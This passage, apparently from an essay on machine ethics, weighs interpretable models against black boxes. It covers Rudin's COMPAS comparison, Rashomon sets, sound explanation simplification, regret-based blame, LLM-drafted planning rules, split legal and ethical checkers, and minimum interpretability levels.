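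The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning program found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. The two models were similarly accurate. Using more factors also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

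Rudin's explanation for such results is that many different models often fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set* and argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes at least one simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, a tendency researchers have proved for specific cases.

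Later work has not settled the matter. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that very short models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), researchers still disagree and lack an objective measure of interpretability, which might help resolve the disagreement.

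The most recent results are evidence against Rudin's view. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested models on 13 real datasets. They measured the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, and an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature scored 0.900. The black boxes ranked about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly. But the interpretable model could not represent features that matter only in combination. Other interpretable models can, such as Rudin's three rules, which combine age with earlier offences.

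Even where an interpretable model is just as accurate, building it takes work. Rudin accepts that this work requires expertise and difficult computation, and considers it worthwhile when the stakes are high. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency, with efficiency measured in specialists' work.

### Accuracy without an agreed answer

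Rudin can compare COMPAS with three rules because police records show who was arrested, but moral choices often have no such record. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) point out in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* that a situation can have several acceptable moral decisions, so a model that departs from the expected answer is not necessarily wrong.

A hospital could score planners against its ethics panel's votes. Suppose the panel splits 60 to 40 on every difficult case. A model that gives one verdict per case can then agree with at most 60% of the votes on those cases, and a simple ranking and a complex planner might both reach that limit. Statistically, the disagreement looks like the noise that lets simple models perform as well as complex ones. But the 40% may have good reasons and may be right. Equal scores would show that both planners predict the majority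 equally well, not that either chooses well.

The argument about Rashomon sets also assumes that the simple and complex models use the same information, but the ordered-values model has no probabilities. A designer who calculates the risks in advance and enters them as facts is following something close to Rudin's advice on preparing data. The ranking then stays short because the designer has already done the difficult work.

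One of Rudin's objections to black boxes is that a separate explanation can't match the box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the box. Hypothetical retrospection avoids this problem when it reports its own arguments in full.

Rudin's more modest policy proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would also work well in machine ethics. The maker of a complex ethical planner could run an ordered-values model on the same scenarios and list every case in which the verdicts differ. An ethics panel could then examine those cases without having to agree on a general measure of moral accuracy.

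### Simplifying the model for one question

A designer can also keep the complex planner and simplify only the explanation. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef that can't bake a cake. The robot's full model covers arm movements, slips and the chance that mixing fails, but the useful explanation is that it has no whisk.

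Their program reaches this answer with four kinds of simplification:

- It drops facts that don't affect the answer, such as the position of the robot's arm.
- It treats each possible result of an action as something the robot can choose, so mixing never fails by chance.
- It replaces the goal with an earlier step that every successful plan must include, such as making the batter.
- It removes actions that are impossible in this setting, such as using a mixer in a cake factory.

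The program starts with only the facts in the goal and adds others until the simplified model supports the answer. It then tries the remaining simplifications and illustrates the result with a sample attempt that fails at the mixing step.

All four simplifications are optimistic. They can make a task look cheaper or more likely to succeed than it is, but never the reverse. If the robot can't bake a cake even when mixing never fails, it can't bake one in reality. More formally, let $M$ be the full model, $T(M)$ the simplified one, and $\kappa$ a limit such as "no policy costs less than 5". A simplification is *universally sound* if, for every such limit,

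$$T(M) \models \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; M \models \kappa$$

Every limit that holds in the simplified model also holds in the full one. The full model may have other limits, because an optimistic model can leave out a real obstacle.

The lost-insulin case shows how this differs from ordinary shortening. If each death is assigned a cost of 10, taking the insulin has an expected cost of 5. To explain why Hal should not wait, a program only has to show that waiting has a higher expected cost. It can ignore the second hour, as if Hal were certain to survive it, because waiting then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is still more than 5. The program could then explain that Hal's 60% risk of dying in the first hour is enough by itself to make waiting the worse choice. "Hal will die if he waits" supports the same choice, but it is not a sound simplification because it exaggerates the case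 against waiting.

This guarantee covers only costs and the probability of reaching a goal, so it would work for a planner that uses expected utility. The non-acceptability score in hypothetical retrospection depends on which other policies are available, so a simplification that changes those policies can change the score of the chosen one. A designer would need new proofs before relying on the method there. A sound explanation can also omit something important to the listener, such as Carla's own risk. Sreedharan and colleagues require the program to label every simplified model as a simplification, so she would know that something is missing, but not what.

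The researchers tested the method on 180 people, in six groups of 30. Participants read why a trip to the airport could not take less than an hour, then answered a question about how to make it faster. Among those who answered correctly, people who saw the fully simplified model took 238 seconds on average, compared with 394 for people who saw the original. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. More people answered correctly in the simplified group, but after the researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed an attention check, the shares of correct answers were about the same (22 of 27 with the simplified model and 18 of 21 with the original).

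People who saw the original model were also slightly more likely to call the explanation satisfying (90% against 85%), perhaps because its length impressed them. But longer text was not always harder, since people took more time when the program left irrelevant actions in the model than when it left in irrelevant facts, even though the text with irrelevant actions was shorter.

With this method, the machine does much of the work that the listener would otherwise do. On standard planning problems, finding a good simplification took an average of about one second to more than three hours, depending on the type of problem. Each simplified model also applies to only one question. A nurse who understands why the robot chose not to wait this time may still be unable to predict what it will do for the next patient.

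### A short rule for a complex idea

Sometimes a complicated moral idea turns out to select the same plans as a simple one. The 2024 paper by Parker and colleagues proves a result of this kind about blame. In its running example, a robot called Anna has five equally important cleaning tasks in a shopping centre, and a customer called Ben may get in the way. Suppose, for illustration, that Anna has three strategies:

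| Anna's strategy | Tasks done if Ben keeps clear | Tasks done if Ben blocks the bins | Largest shortfall from the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins first | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Floor first | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Windows first | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If Anna starts with the floor and Ben keeps clear, an accuser can object that starting with the bins would have got everything done. Anna is then passively responsible for the unfinished task. An *excuse* is another way Ben could have behaved that would have made Anna's strategy better than the accuser's. Anna has none, because starting with the floor never beats starting with the bins, so Parker and colleagues call this passive responsibility *inexcusable*. Anna would have had an excuse for starting with the windows, because that does better than starting with the bins when Ben blocks them.

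A robot can try to limit both kinds of blame before it acts, by considering the worst blame each strategy could lead to. The paper proves three results about such a robot:

1. A strategy minimises passive responsibility exactly when it minimises regret, the largest shortfall in the table. Bins first and floor first both do so.
2. A strategy minimises inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when it is *non-dominated*, meaning that no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. Bins first and windows first both qualify.
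3. At least one strategy always passes both tests. Here it is bins first.

The proof of the third result starts with a strategy that minimises regret. Whenever another strategy dominates the current one, the proof switches to that strategy. The new strategy does at least as well in every case, so its regret can't be greater. There are only finitely many distinct strategies, so the switching must end at one that minimises regret and that no other strategy dominates.

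A designer can therefore leave accusations and excuses out of the program and write two comparisons instead. The hospital can still truthfully explain the choice in terms of blame, even though the program never calculated it. Parker and colleagues also express regret in terms of values instead of numbers. Their program could report that two strategies might both cause an avoidable violation of some value, but that one would satisfy another value in compensation. They argue that people without technical training would find this more meaningful than regret scores of 0.8 and 0.4, but they do not test this claim.

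Some intuitive ideas about blame don't reduce to a usable rule. Anna's excuse for starting with the windows is weak, because that choice could gain one task but could lose three. Parker and colleagues considered requiring an excuse to match the accusation in size, but found that this can produce a circle in which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

The result removes the trade-off within its setting, because the simple rule and the complex idea lead to the same choices. However, that setting excludes probabilities. If Ben blocks the bins 95% of the time, doing the windows first completes 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.95 tasks on average, and doing the bins first completes only 2.15, yet doing the windows first fails the regret test. Parker and colleagues accept that the strategy with the least regret in the worst case may not be the best overall. They also leave open how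 much computation it would take to check every strategy against everything other people might do.

When utility is the only theory, hypothetical retrospection has a similar shortcut, which is to replace its arguments with expected utility. This shortcut can fail when there are several theories, which is the case the planner is meant to handle.

### Language models that draft the rules

A planner with explicit rules can cite them in its explanations, but writing rules for every situation takes a great deal of work. The principle of helping people might justify an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who needs a hospital, but not for one on holiday. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype in which a language model does the drafting:

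1. The user enters a planning problem, any assumptions about it, and principles such as privacy or beneficence.
2. The language model drafts rules for that problem in ordinary language and gives a reason for each.
3. The user adds, deletes and edits rules, and rates the importance of each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5.
4. The language model turns the rules into planning code, which the user checks.
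5. A conversion program expresses the code as costs for actions, and a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, finds a plan. The user sees it next to the plan that the same planner makes without the rules.

The language model never chooses the plan. If the reason it gives for a rule is plausible but doesn't reflect how it arrived at the rule, the user can still judge the rule on its merits, and the planner will apply whatever the user approves. This avoids much of the problem with language models' explanations of their own verdicts.

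The evidence so far concerns the drafting. In tests with an open model from early 2025, the method successfully produced code 82.2% of the time, and its rules scored 0.82 on a measure of how similar texts are in meaning. Current language models would probably do better. Neither figure shows whether the rules were morally sound, and two rules can be similar in meaning even if only one contains a crucial exception.

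Choosing the rules still involves the trade-off. A user can correct a bad rule on the screen more easily than notice a missing one. The importance ratings also need a justification, and the way the program converts them into penalties determines whether many small violations can outweigh a serious one. Checking the code requires knowledge of a specialised planning language, and Zhong and colleagues admit that their intended users are unlikely to have it. A carer who can't read the code has to trust that it matches the rules she approved.

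### Separate legal and ethical checkers

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, divide the work between three programs. Their example is a company that moves personal data between servers inside and outside the European Union. The planner finds the lowest-cost plan and sends it to a legal checker, which rejects it if any action is illegal, such as moving data out of the EU against the owner's wishes. The planner then submits the plan with the next lowest cost, and continues until it has a set number of legal plans.

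An ethical checker chooses among these plans with a ranking of six criteria: technical safety, data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory protection, and using as little data as possible. The ranking works like the one in the ordered-values model, except that each criterion can have several grades, such as high, medium and low safety. If a designer gives several criteria the same rank, the checker combines them with a voting rule.

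This arrangement lets lawyers and ethicists each maintain the part they understand. It also allows short explanations, since the legal checker can report the forbidden transfer and the ethical checker can report the criterion that decided between two plans. Somebody still has to defend the ranking, in which a small gain in efficiency outweighs any gain in regulatory protection.

The order of the steps creates a less visible problem. Suppose the planner stops after finding three legal plans, and the fourth cheapest is by far the safest. The ethical checker never receives that plan, so cost has in effect outranked safety, even though safety comes first on the list. The checker's report that it chose the safest plan it received would be accurate, but a fair explanation would also have to mention the limit of three, which belongs to a different program.

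Hayashi and colleagues describe their ethical checker as relativist because it picks the best available plan without judging whether any plan is right or wrong. If every legal plan is bad, it will still pick one. Their experiments measured how often the programs had to communicate and how long they took, but not whether the choices were good or the reasons easy to follow. The design makes each part simpler, but people have to understand how the parts fit together.

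### Setting a minimum for each kind of agent

Vijayaraghavan and Badea ask how much interpretability each kind of moral agent needs. They arrange the options by how hard they are to build. The easiest is a black box with no explanation, followed by a black box with explanations added afterwards. Next comes *algorithmic transparency*, which they treat as formal guarantees about how an agent will behave. The hardest is *decomposability*, an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision. Their main recommendations are:

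| Situation | Minimum they recommend |
|---|---|
| Black box with a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or decisions that stay consistent across important groups of people |
| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus step-by-step explanations for particular tasks |
| Many agents working together | Limits on each agent that combine into limits on the group |
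| Several kinds of people involved | Explanations suited to each of them |

The minimum transparency an agent needs also rises with its influence. For example, a program that sorts the news so that its owner sees cheerful stories first may need no transparency while only one person uses it. If a company sells it to the public, it could help divide a population into groups that see different news, so people have more reason to demand an account of how it works.

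With a minimum standard for explainability, the designer can rule out models that explain too little and choose the best performer among the rest, rather than weighing every gain in performance against every loss in clarity. The blood robot has a single purpose, so a guarantee that it will never sound its horn near the theatre might be enough. A home-care robot that could face Hal's dilemma would need to explain its steps. Hypothetical retrospection might meet that requirement, because each of its arguments is a step that someone can inspect.

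Someone still has to set the minimum and decide which category an agent belongs to. Vijayaraghavan and Badea offer their levels as general safety rules based on limited evidence, and expect them to change as more evidence becomes available. They also warn that step-by-step explanations can oversimplify, so an agent might meet the requirement with reasons that leave out what matters.

A harder problem is that decisions that need more explanation also tend to need more complex models. Life-and-death decisions call for the clearest reasons, and they are also where small probabilities and conflicting moral theories matter most. Setting a lower minimum for routine deliveries makes those robots easier to build, but it does not shorten the explanation Carla would need.
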